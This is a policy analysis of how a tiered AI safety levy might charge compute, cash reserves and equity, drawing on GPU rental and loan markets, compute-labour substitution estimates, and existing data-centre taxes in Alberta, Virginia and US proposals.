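Over a year or more, developers can turn money into compute on a large scale. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute also tripled in 2025. But in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

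A levy could allow for the delay by giving cash a lower weight than chips. If the levy is concerned with the computing a developer could do over the next H months, and cash takes T months to become working chips, a simple weight is

weight on cash = (H − T) / H

The weight is zero if T is longer than H. If H is 12 months and T is nine, cash counts for a quarter of its value. The developer with $5bn of chips and $45bn in cash has a weighted holding of $16.25bn and owes $805m. If its cash could not buy any working compute within the year, it would owe only the $80m due on its chips.

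This weight describes a single developer, which can get chips sooner by outbidding others. All developers together can't use more chips than factories have made, however much cash they hold. In a shortage, cash therefore affects which developer leads more than how much computing the industry does.

### How fast compute becomes money

Owners of chips can rent them out, sell them or borrow against them. Chips were easy to rent out in 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) ("What GPU depreciation?"), a Russian news report, cites figures from the data company Silicon Data showing that the hourly rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by August. Developers can rent out chips too, and xAI has agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic.

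The chips' value is harder to determine. Silicon Data puts the rent for the newer B200 at just under $5 an hour in January and about $5.50 to $5.80 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 120% rise since January, using figures that the investment firm a16z took from another data company, Ornn. If officials valued hardware by its rent, the levy would depend heavily on whose figures they used.

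Forecasts have been no more reliable. In late 2025 Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* reported research by the software company Cast AI showing that the rent for one type of H100 machine had fallen 88% between January 2024 and September 2025. Cast AI expected prices to fall sharply in the following quarters, but rents rose instead. According to a16z, rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if the chips had lost value evenly over six years.

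A seller in the Chinese resale market asked 3.4m yuan for an H100 server that could earn at most about 85,000 yuan a month in rent. The asking price equals about 40 months of that rent, before electricity and other costs, so a buyer would need rents to stay high for years to recover the price. This was one seller's price, and nobody had yet agreed to pay it.

Loans let a company raise cash from chips while continuing to use them. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $8.5bn against chips and Meta's contract to use them, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). CoreWeave's contracts with Meta were worth at least $19bn. Moody's rated the loan A3, and Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm that worked on the deal, calls it the first investment-grade loan backed by GPUs. The loan was also non-recourse, which generally means that if the borrower fails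 to pay, lenders can claim the pledged assets but not the rest of the company. Converge Digest gives the interest rate as either about 5.9% fixed or 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark overnight borrowing rate.

In August CoreWeave borrowed another $2.6bn, this time at 5.5 points above SOFR, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026). The loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it average only three, so lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for ageing chips. CoreWeave's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis, say in *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) that the terms reflect lenders' confidence in long-term demand for GPUs. But lenders charged 3.25 points more than before, or $32.5m a year on every $1bn borrowed. Some of the increase may reflect CoreWeave's other debts or a change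 in the market, but it suggests that chips are much better security when a reliable customer has already agreed to rent them.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

A developer's money pays for people and data as well as compute. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese companies. Anthropic's figures are less certain because they come from press reports, including a projection made near the end of the year, while the Chinese companies' figures come from stock-market filings.

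| Company and period | Total spending | Research compute | Compute for customers | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7bn | 42% | 28% | 30% for staff and other costs together | |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $314m | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $312m | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

If compute became more expensive, AI developers could spend more on researchers, who might design better experiments and need fewer of them. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers, a developer that wants the same research at the lowest cost cuts its compute per researcher by σ%. Compute and researchers are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, a developer needs them in fixed proportions.

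Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They describe research effort with the formula

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour, γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. The study uses figures on compute, staff and wages at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each company's compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. Its main estimate of σ is 2.58, which means researchers are a good substitute for compute.

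They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. As models grow, each experiment takes more compute, so cheaper chips don't necessarily buy more experiments. The estimate in this version is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

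The data are too limited to show which version is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to estimate many of the wages. They also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of large experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The main estimate also depends on how they calculate compute prices. A different method lowers it to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers complements, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

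Both researchers later contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings "inconclusive". It proposes that companies randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and compute, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as much of either. Tadepalli (2026) uses 0.61 in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, with a range from zero to 0.83, but took the 0.61 from an existing economic model. The compute in that paper runs AI researchers, not experiments, so 0.61 is not a new answer to Whitfill and Wu's question.

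The consequences for a levy are large. This table's last column uses Whitfill and Wu's formula with equal weights on compute and researchers.

| σ | Compute per researcher after compute doubles in price | Researchers needed to make up for losing half the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | falls by 83% | 1.6 times as many |
| 0.61 | falls by 34% | 3.6 times as many |
| 0 | does not change | no number is enough |

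The case for charging all research spending is stronger if σ is 2.58, because a wealthy developer can then avoid much of a compute levy by hiring. If σ is close to zero, compute limits research however much money the developer has, so there is little reason to charge its cash as well.

The boundary between labour and compute may also be disappearing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, found that Anthropic's Opus 5 used experimental compute better when it spent more compute on reasoning. A charge on research compute would cover these automated researchers, but not human researchers or purchases of training data, on which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*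 finds almost no public figures.

### Why a company's valuation is a third thing

A company can't spend the value of its equity directly. It has to sell new shares, and the cost to existing owners depends on the price. To raise an amount K when the company is worth V, it must sell new investors a fraction

K / (V + K)

If the $90bn developer in the earlier example falls in value to $40bn, it has to sell a fifth of the company instead of a tenth to raise $10bn, though it has as many chips as before.

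Share prices and compute prices can move in opposite directions. Asianet Newsable reported a sharp rise in GPU rental prices during a sell-off of AI shares, in which CoreWeave and Nebius were among the hardest hit. A levy on these companies' equity would have raised less while customers were paying more to use their chips.

Developers and their suppliers can also exchange capital for compute without using cash. Suppose a cloud company takes a 10% stake in a developer in return for $10bn of computing over five years. The developer gains $2bn of compute a year, but a levy on its reserves or on the hardware it owns would collect nothing extra.

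Meta's long-term contract to rent computing helped CoreWeave borrow money for expansion. A levy on every form of capital could charge for the same hardware twice, once directly and again through the value it adds to CoreWeave's shares. A levy on capital minus debts would instead undercount computing. A developer that bought $10bn of chips with an $8.5bn loan would have only $1.5bn to declare, although it could use all the chips.

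### What happens when the law charges one form

A charge on owned chips encourages developers to rent. Suppose a developer sells its $50bn of hardware to five new cloud companies, $10bn to each, and rents it back. Under the hypothetical schedule, each cloud company owes $180m, so the total levy falls from $4.18bn to $900m for the same computing. The sale would not reduce the levy if the buyers were already in the top band, or if the law treated rented chips as belonging to whoever uses them.

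A charge on reserves encourages developers to spend them. Let i be the interest rate on cash, R the yearly return on chips after all costs except the levy, and τ the rate of the levy on each. A developer would rather hold chips than cash if

R − τ(chips) > i − τ(cash)

Only the difference between the two levy rates affects this choice. With interest at 4%, the return on chips must exceed the following levels.

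| Levy | Return needed for chips to beat cash | Return needed for chips to beat paying shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 4% |
| 10% on chips only | 14% | 14% |
| 10% on cash only | −6% | 4% |
| 10% on both | 4% | 14% |

The last column assumes that shareholders can also earn 4% elsewhere without paying the levy. A common rate then discourages chip purchases no more than a levy on chips alone does, because chips must still earn 14%. It also gives the developer a reason to pay out its reserves to shareholders. If the developer can't or won't do so, the common rate discourages purchases less than the chip levy does, because chips again have to earn only 4%. A levy on cash alone could make it worthwhile to buy chips at a loss.

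A levy on cash leaves developers less money for later purchases. At 10% a year, $45bn would shrink to about $27bn in five years, before interest. But some developers may hold reserves so that they can afford to pause. A developer with $10bn in the bank and running costs of $5bn a year could survive for two years without revenue. A 10% levy would take $1bn in the first year, enough to fund 2.4 months of the pause, whereas a developer that spent its reserve on chips the day before the assessment would owe nothing on cash.

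### South Korea's tax on retained earnings

South Korea introduced a tax in 2015 to discourage large companies from hoarding cash. The tax was 10% of retained earnings minus investment spending, according to International Tax Review's *Notable 2015 tax law amendments affecting foreign invested companies and foreign individuals*. In a simplified example, a company that kept 100bn won of its earnings and invested 60bn would owe 4bn. The government hoped that companies would invest more, raise wages or pay larger dividends.

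Most affected companies paid larger dividends and did little to raise wages. Some evidence suggests that investment rose modestly, but *투자․상생협력촉진세제의 효과성 평가*, a Korean evaluation of the tax and its 2018 successor, found that investment fell after these taxes applied and that wages did not rise significantly. It concluded that the taxes had raised revenue without changing companies' behaviour as intended.

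The larger dividends may not be entirely due to the tax. From 2015 to 2017 South Korea also cut investors' taxes on dividends from companies that significantly increased them. Lee and Lee (2024), in *Taxes, Payout Policy, and Share Prices*, found that companies that qualified for this tax cut paid substantially more.

Even so, South Korea's experience is a reason to doubt that companies would automatically spend taxed reserves on chips, since they may prefer to give the money to shareholders. AI developers may respond differently, because many of their investors want them to grow as fast as possible. Shareholders who receive the money can also buy new shares in the same developer later, so the developer could still raise money to expand, though it would have lost the reserves that could support it during a pause.

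South Korea's tax base would also miss many AI developers. Anthropic spent about $9.7bn in 2025 and took in $4.5bn, so it had no earnings to retain and paid for part of its spending with investors' money. A levy on its reserves would have to be based on its cash. The levy would also have to exclude the deduction for investment, because a developer could otherwise reduce its bill by buying chips.

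### The American tax on university endowments

The United States has a tiered tax on income from another kind of reserve, the investments of some wealthy private universities. Under a 2017 law, these universities paid a flat 1.4% on their net investment income, which includes interest, dividends, rents and gains from selling assets. A 2025 law replaced the flat rate with three rates, which took effect in 2026. The tax still applies to income, but the law firm O'Melveny explains that the rate now depends on the market value of a university's investments per student.

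| Endowment per student | Rate on net investment income |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $750,000 | 1.4% |
| $750,000 to $2m | 4% |
| Above $2m | 8% |

The House of Representatives wanted a top rate of 21%, according to the law firm Sidley (2025). The final law also raised the minimum number of tuition-paying students from 500 to 3,000, which freed many smaller institutions from the tax (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025).

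Each threshold is a notch, because crossing it changes the rate on all the income. A university with 10,000 students, a $20bn endowment and $1bn of investment income would have exactly $2m per student and owe $40m. One more dollar of endowment would raise the bill to $80m, and admitting one more student would bring it back down to $40m. The top rate is still light compared with the invented schedule's, since 8% of a 5% return is 0.4% of the endowment a year.

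Universities might also avoid the endowment tax by setting up separate charities to hold their endowments or by charging tuition to only 499 students, as the Tax Policy Center suggested when the minimum was still 500 tuition-paying students. AI developers could similarly leave cash with a parent company or an affiliated foundation until they needed it, unless the law counted the whole group's money together.

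The new rates are too recent to show how universities respond. PBS News (2025) reported hiring freezes and layoffs before the rates took effect, but Harvard, Yale and Stanford cited the tax as only one of many reasons. Revenue forecasts also vary widely. *The Endowment Tax Serves No Clear Purpose*, from the Tax Policy Center, expects less than $1bn over ten years, while The Washington Times (2025) cites an estimate of $1.7bn in 2026 alone from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

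Measuring wealth per student keeps the law from charging a university more just because it is large. An AI levy could similarly measure a developer's reserves against its running costs and exempt, for example, two years' worth of those costs. But if running costs included compute, a developer could earn a larger exemption by scaling faster. On Anthropic's 2025 figures, a two-year exemption would be $19.4bn if it counted all costs and $5.8bn if it counted only staff and other non-compute costs. The smaller exemption would reward expansion less, but it would not cover compute contracts that a developer had to keep paying during a pause.

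### When one rate would make sense

A common rate on compute and reserves would be reasonable if developers could turn cash into working chips within weeks at a predictable price, and if money advanced dangerous work about as much whether spent on chips, researchers or data. Officials would also need to be able to value chips reliably. These conditions are poorly met in 2026. A common rate would suit a levy aimed at a developer's power to expand later better than one aimed at its current computing, though developers could still reduce what they owe by paying cash out to shareholders before the assessment and raising it again afterwards.

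With separate schedules, the charge on compute could use physical units, such as the computing capacity a developer controls, so that the bill wouldn't change with the price of chips. Under the invented schedule, a developer with $20bn of hardware owes $1.18bn, but it would owe $1.88bn if the market value of the same chips rose by 35%. The compute charge would also have to include rented chips and ignore loans, so that a developer couldn't reduce its bill by changing how it paid for chips.

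Reserves would need a much lower rate, or none. A government that did charge them could use the average balance over the year, so that developers would save little by making a purchase just before the assessment. It could exempt money in a locked account that developers could use to pay staff and existing bills during a pause, but not to buy or rent more compute. Officials could update the weight on cash as delivery times changed. If a glut of chips cut the wait from nine months to three, the weight in the earlier example would rise from a quarter to three quarters.

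A levy meant only to slow scaling would not need a separate charge on equity. When a developer sells shares for cash, the money enters its reserves. When it exchanges shares for computing time, the charge on compute applies once it starts using that time.

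## Thresholds, measurement and avoidance in actual levies

The levies that come closest in practice to a charge on compute fall on data centres. The legislators who drafted them had to decide what to measure, how large a data centre must be before it pays, and who pays when one company owns the chips and another uses them. This is how the main ones stood in early December 2026:

| Levy | What it charges | Rate | Who pays | Main purpose |
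|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta, starts 31 December 2026 | Hardware in grid-connected data centres of 75 megawatts (MW) or more | Up to 2% a year | Whoever possesses the hardware | A public share of AI's gains |
| Virginia, in force since July 2026 | Electricity, except at centres that mainly provide internet or phone service | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | Operators | State revenue |
| Senator Wyden's draft bill | Receipts, except those of small local operators | Undecided, but higher for hyperscalers | Operators | Help for displaced workers |
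| Senator Gallego's white paper | Receipts | 10% | Data centres | Partly local grid upgrades |
| Senator Warren's proposal | Energy use | None given | Data centres | Household energy bills and a fairer share of AI's gains |
| Representative Salinas's bill | Electricity at centres above 1 MW | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres | Public land, housing, clean-up and infrastructure |

(Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that run vast networks of data centres.)

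None of these levies is designed to make AI development safer. Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 package comes closest to linking tax and safety. It would require developers to give the government access to frontier models before release, and would also change how data centres are taxed, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. But the tax change has no safety condition. The Tax Foundation explains that it would deny AI data centres an immediate write-off for their investment unless the buildings earned a high rating for energy and environmental efficiency. A legislature could use the same design with a safety certificate instead, if a reliable one existed.

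### Alberta's charge on hardware

Like the invented schedule, Alberta's levy is charged on hardware every year. Data centres that rely on the grid pay the full 2%, those that have a grid connection but generate their own power pay 1%, and those off the grid pay nothing, according to BLG's *Data centre regulation in Alberta* (2026).

The levy is lower than its rate suggests because its formula, set out in Mondaq's *Powering The Cloud*, counts only 45% of the cost of equipment less than four years old. A data centre with $1bn of new chips would owe at most 2% of $450m, or $9m. A developer in the top band of the invented schedule would owe $100m on the same chips.

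A company can also subtract the levy from its provincial corporate tax, in the year it pays or over the next seven. A company that owes $9m in levy and $12m in corporate tax pays $12m in total, while one that owes no corporate tax pays $9m. The levy thus works as a minimum tax. Technology minister Nate Glubish defended it on 30 November, saying it stops foreign companies from avoiding Alberta's taxes by moving profits offshore (Palliser Post, *Alberta minister defends data centre levy as opposition raises cost concerns*, 2026). In a safety levy, the same credit would be a serious flaw, because a developer with large enough profits could buy more chips without paying more tax.

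Tying Alberta's levy to grid power caused problems before the levy even started. Critics feared that an operator could promise to stay off the grid, pay nothing and then draw grid power anyway. In December 2025, *Amendments to Bill 12* (Legislative Assembly of Alberta, 2025) set a minimum rate of 1% for any data centre with a direct or indirect grid connection. A centre that made half its power on site and took the rest from the grid would have paid 1% under the original formula and 1.5% under the amended one. The government later decided that electricity rules already closed the loophole. It proposed a bill to base the rate on the grid power each centre actually uses, according to the Western Standard.

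The 75 MW threshold is a notch, meaning that the full charge applies as soon as a data centre reaches it. If a one-gigawatt data centre holds about $21bn of servers, as Epoch AI's figures imply, a 75 MW centre would hold about $1.6bn of them and owe roughly $14m a year, while a 74 MW centre would owe nothing.

### Virginia's charge on electricity

A one-gigawatt data centre in Virginia that ran at full power all year would use 8.76bn kilowatt-hours and owe about $96m in electricity consumption tax, about 1% of the $8.5bn that such a centre costs each year. The tax runs until 30 June 2028. It covers power that operators generate themselves, according to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026).

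TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the tax Pigouvian, since electricity use is a reasonable proxy for the harm data centres do to their neighbours. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* (2026) describes it as a way to balance the budget, and the tax's unusual refund supports that reading. Once the state has collected $600m in a year, it returns the excess to data centres in proportion to the electricity they used. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, refunds begin when data centres average about 6.2 gigawatts over the year. If they used twice that much, the refunds would cut the effective rate to 0.55 cents. The effective rate therefore falls as the industry grows beyond that point, which is the reverse of what a tiered levy should do.

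Virginia also kept its sales tax exemption for data centre equipment, which costs the state roughly three times as much as the new tax can raise. In June the state Senate suggested a fee on data centres' diesel generators, tiered by capacity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The final budget adopted the flat charge instead.

Warren's proposal might not be tiered either. Jacobs, in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*, quotes her as writing that "the bigger the data center, the more they pay", but a flat charge per kilowatt-hour would also have that effect. The rate itself would have to rise with size to discourage the largest centres more strongly.

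### Receipts, and the computing nobody buys

Wyden and Gallego would tax data centres' gross receipts. If a centre sold $10bn of computing and had costs of $8.5bn, a 10% tax would take $1bn of its $1.5bn profit, and a 3% tax would take $300m. The Cato Institute warns that even the low single-digit rate Wyden first suggested could push total taxes above 100% of profits in some parts of the country.

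Like a token tax, an ordinary receipts tax would miss the training that a developer does in its own data centre. Wyden's staff noticed this problem, though their concern was lost revenue. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would assign the largest companies a minimum level of receipts based on their costs:

deemed receipts = part of the cost of assets + yearly expenses + a profit markup

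The tax would apply to actual or deemed receipts, whichever were larger. For example, a developer that used a data centre only for its own research might have $3bn of asset costs and $1bn of expenses counted for the year. A 20% markup on these costs would give it deemed receipts of $4.8bn, and a 3% tax would be $144m. This rule would turn a tax on sales into something close to a tax on compute, including research compute. The white paper mentions possible thresholds of $25bn of data centre assets for an operator and $2bn of yearly data centre expenses for a customer.

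Wyden released a draft bill in October. He will chair the Senate Finance Committee in 2027, after Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections.

The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) says the tax would fund help for workers. In *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), Mayer Brown expects sponsors to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, but thinks a data centre tax is unlikely to pass except as part of a larger bill, such as one to fund highways.

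Political conditions favour some kind of tax. Voters backed limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-November, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). With 55 or 56 Senate seats, Democrats would still need four or five Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Akin thinks Democrats could find those votes more easily for removing tax breaks than for a new excise. Republican senator Bernie Moreno would go further and impose a 100% tax on the state and local incentives that large AI data centres receive, which would cancel the benefit of exemptions like Virginia's.

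### Splitting up to stay small

A tiered levy collects less on the same hardware when more companies own it. Splitting the $50bn developer into five equal firms would cut the total bill from $4.18bn to $900m, the same saving as selling its chips to five cloud companies and renting them back. Fifty firms with $1bn each would owe nothing.

A legislative committee in Wyoming argued over a small version of this problem. Its bill would tax data centres of at least one acre as industrial rather than commercial property. Representative J.R. Riggins asked whether the acre referred to a building or a whole site, because a company could spread several buildings over five acres and keep each one smaller than an acre. Senator Cale Case, who had suggested the threshold to exempt office server rooms, doubted that companies would bother. Industrial classification raises the taxable share of a property's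 value by only two percentage points. "Their game is much bigger than that," he said, according to Cowboy State Daily. The committee advanced the bill 13 to 1.

Case may be right about Wyoming. On a $1bn data centre, two percentage points add $20m of taxable value, which costs $1.4m a year at an illustrative tax rate of 7%. But splitting the $50bn developer would save $3.28bn a year, enough to justify extensive legal work.

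The usual remedy for splitting a business to stay under a threshold is to add related companies together before applying it. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) combines all of an operator's data centres with those of any operator it does not deal with at arm's length, as independent businesses would. Two sister companies with 40 MW each would therefore both pay. The act also applies the threshold to capacity at any time in the year, so switching off servers in December would not avoid the levy.

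By contrast, Salinas's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (2026), applies its 1 MW threshold to each facility separately. The threshold is so low that developers would seldom gain by splitting up a data centre, since avoiding the levy on a one-gigawatt project would take about a thousand separate sites.

Deciding which AI companies are related is harder, because developers and their suppliers often own parts of one another. A rule that combined companies only above 50% ownership would miss a cloud company that owned a tenth of a developer and supplied most of its chips. A 10% threshold could combine two rivals that shared an investor. If each had $10bn of hardware, their combined bill would be $1.18bn instead of $360m. Wyden's staff would look beyond ownership to loans, guarantees and other arrangements that amount to control.

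A developer could also split into firms with separate owners and separate research. That would shrink the largest project, which is the purpose of the levy, but it would also add competitors, which makes the race more dangerous in Gan's model.

### What a tax authority can measure

Electricity is the easiest base to measure. Virginia's utilities, which already read the meters, collect the tax and pass it on to the state. But a meter does not show what the chips are doing, so legislators have to write exemptions. Alberta excluded qualifying cryptocurrency mining equipment from its data centre levy, effective 1 January 2026, according to Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta excludes qualifying cryptocurrency mining equipment from data centre levy calculations* (2026). If such an exemption covered chips that can also run AI, inspectors would have to check how operators used them.

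Alberta bases its levy on what equipment cost, as recorded on invoices, not on its current market price, so the bill does not rise when chips become scarce. Under the act, a company that buys second-hand equipment must divide the purchase price by 75%, 45% or 15%, depending on the equipment's age. If it pays $45m for two-year-old chips, it must declare $100m, roughly what they cost new. Without this rule, companies could lower their bills by selling used chips to one another.

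Total FLOP takes more work to establish:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second × seconds × share of capacity used

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and uses 40% of that capacity over a year. The total is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors can count the chips and look up their speed, but the 40% comes from the developer's own records.

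Research compute is even harder to measure. Calero's check subtracts the compute that serves customers from the total. Auditors could estimate customer compute from the number of tokens sold, since a language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. They could then compare the token count with sales. Tokens used by the developer's own coding systems would have to count as research, even though they come from the same models and chips that serve customers.

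Subtraction also magnifies errors, and the problem worsens as a developer's sales grow. On Anthropic's 2025 spending figures, overstating customer compute by 10% would understate research compute by about 7%. For a company with four times as much customer compute as research compute, the same error would understate research compute by 40%.

### Triggers in European and Californian law

Existing AI laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, not how much they owe. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Its strictest duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500m in revenue the previous year.

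The European test for systemic risk does not depend on revenue, so it can cover a start-up that has sold nothing. California's SB 53 uses a revenue test, so it would exempt the same start-up from its heaviest duties, even if the start-up's model were larger than any rival's. A levy that copied California's test would miss the start-up too, as would a token tax.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, used cost instead of revenue. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that the final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100m of compute to train. The governor vetoed the bill. If a dollar buys 49% more computing each year, a training run that costs $100m today would cost about $45m in two years and fall below the cost threshold, though the model would be no less dangerous.

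Pistillo and colleagues favour compute thresholds because regulators can estimate training compute in advance and verify it afterwards. But they regard compute as an imprecise guide to harm, and would use a threshold only to trigger closer scrutiny. Their argument supports using compute to choose which developers to inspect more than it supports charging for every FLOP.

A charge also gives developers a stronger reason to understate their compute than a reporting threshold does. A developer far above a reporting threshold gains nothing by understating its compute slightly, but under the invented charge on research compute, a developer that used 20 units and declared 19 would save about $725m. The reporting thresholds also apply to the compute used to train individual models, whereas a charge on research compute would need a yearly total that included every experiment.

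### Who should pay for rented compute

Suppose a cloud company owns $100bn of chips and rents equal shares to ten developers. Under the invented schedule, the bill depends heavily on whom the law charges:

| Who pays | Total levy |
|---|---|
| The cloud company | $9.18bn |
| The ten developers | $1.8bn |
| Both | $10.98bn |

Charging the owner of rented chips would raise small tenants' rents as much as large tenants', because the owner's size would set the rate. Charging the user suits a safety levy better, because the user decides what to train. Charging both would tax rented chips twice and so favour developers that own their hardware.

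Alberta charges whoever has lawful possession of the equipment, including a company that leases it. A developer that leased whole servers would therefore pay the levy, but one that bought computing time on a cloud company's machines probably would not. Wyden's draft approach charges the operator, though a customer that uses more than half of a data centre's services can bring the centre under the stricter rules on deemed receipts.

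A government could charge the user and have the cloud company collect the money, as Virginia's utilities do. But a developer could rent from five cloud companies and look small to each. Each supplier could therefore collect a basic rate and report the customer's use to the tax authority, which would add up the reports and bill the developer for the rest. Income tax works in much the same way for people with several jobs. To keep chips from going uncounted, the law could let owners exclude chips they rent out only if they name the user.

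Short rentals also need a rule. A developer that rented $20bn of chips for three months would hold an average of $5bn over the year and owe $80m. A levy based on holdings on 31 December could charge it $1.18bn or nothing, depending on whether the rental covered that date.

### Whether data centres would move away

Companies often say that a tax will drive them out. When Virginia considered ending its sales tax exemption, the Data Center Coalition said this would "effectively halt investment", according to AP (2026). Virginia kept the exemption, so the claim was not tested. Executives also told The Logic (2025) that Alberta's levy could slow investment. The Government of Alberta's *AI Data Centres in Alberta* now reports that a project worth more than C$13bn is under construction, but Alberta's levy is a weak test because companies can credit it against other taxes.

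Estimates of the effect of tax breaks are mixed. Wingfield reports that Virginia's legislative auditors calculated that each dollar the state gave up through its tax exemption brought back about 48 cents in other revenue. An analysis for the State of Georgia assumed, rather than found, that 70% of data centre activity would have come without the state's tax break, which implies that the other 30% came because of it.

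Neither estimate is much of a guide to the effects of a heavy levy. Virginia's exemption saves a buyer 5.3% of the price of equipment, while the top rate of the invented schedule costs 30% over five years. Moving to a neighbouring state is also easier than moving abroad. Other obstacles can matter more than tax. TaxProf Blog describes a developer that abandoned its part of a huge Virginia project after local resistance and a zoning error.

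Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that the Tax Foundation warns federal proposals to end tax breaks could push investment overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute expects companies to build American data centres even without subsidies, but thinks they would go abroad if the United States blocked them. Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign data centres that serve American customers, though they would tax data centres in space.

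A safety levy has most reason to charge research work such as training runs, which may also be the easiest to move. A training run can take place almost anywhere with chips and power, while customers notice slow responses from a distant data centre. A tax on local hardware or electricity could therefore push research abroad while services used by customers stay at home.

The EU AI Act avoids part of this problem by covering developers that offer models in Europe, wherever they trained them. A levy could count a developer's research compute worldwide as a condition of selling in the country. Under the invented charge on research compute, a developer with 12 units at home and eight abroad would owe $5.6bn if the levy counted all 20 units, but $1.2bn if it counted only the 12 at home. Inspectors would need foreign governments' help to verify the eight units abroad, and the rule would not cover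 a developer that sold nothing in the country.
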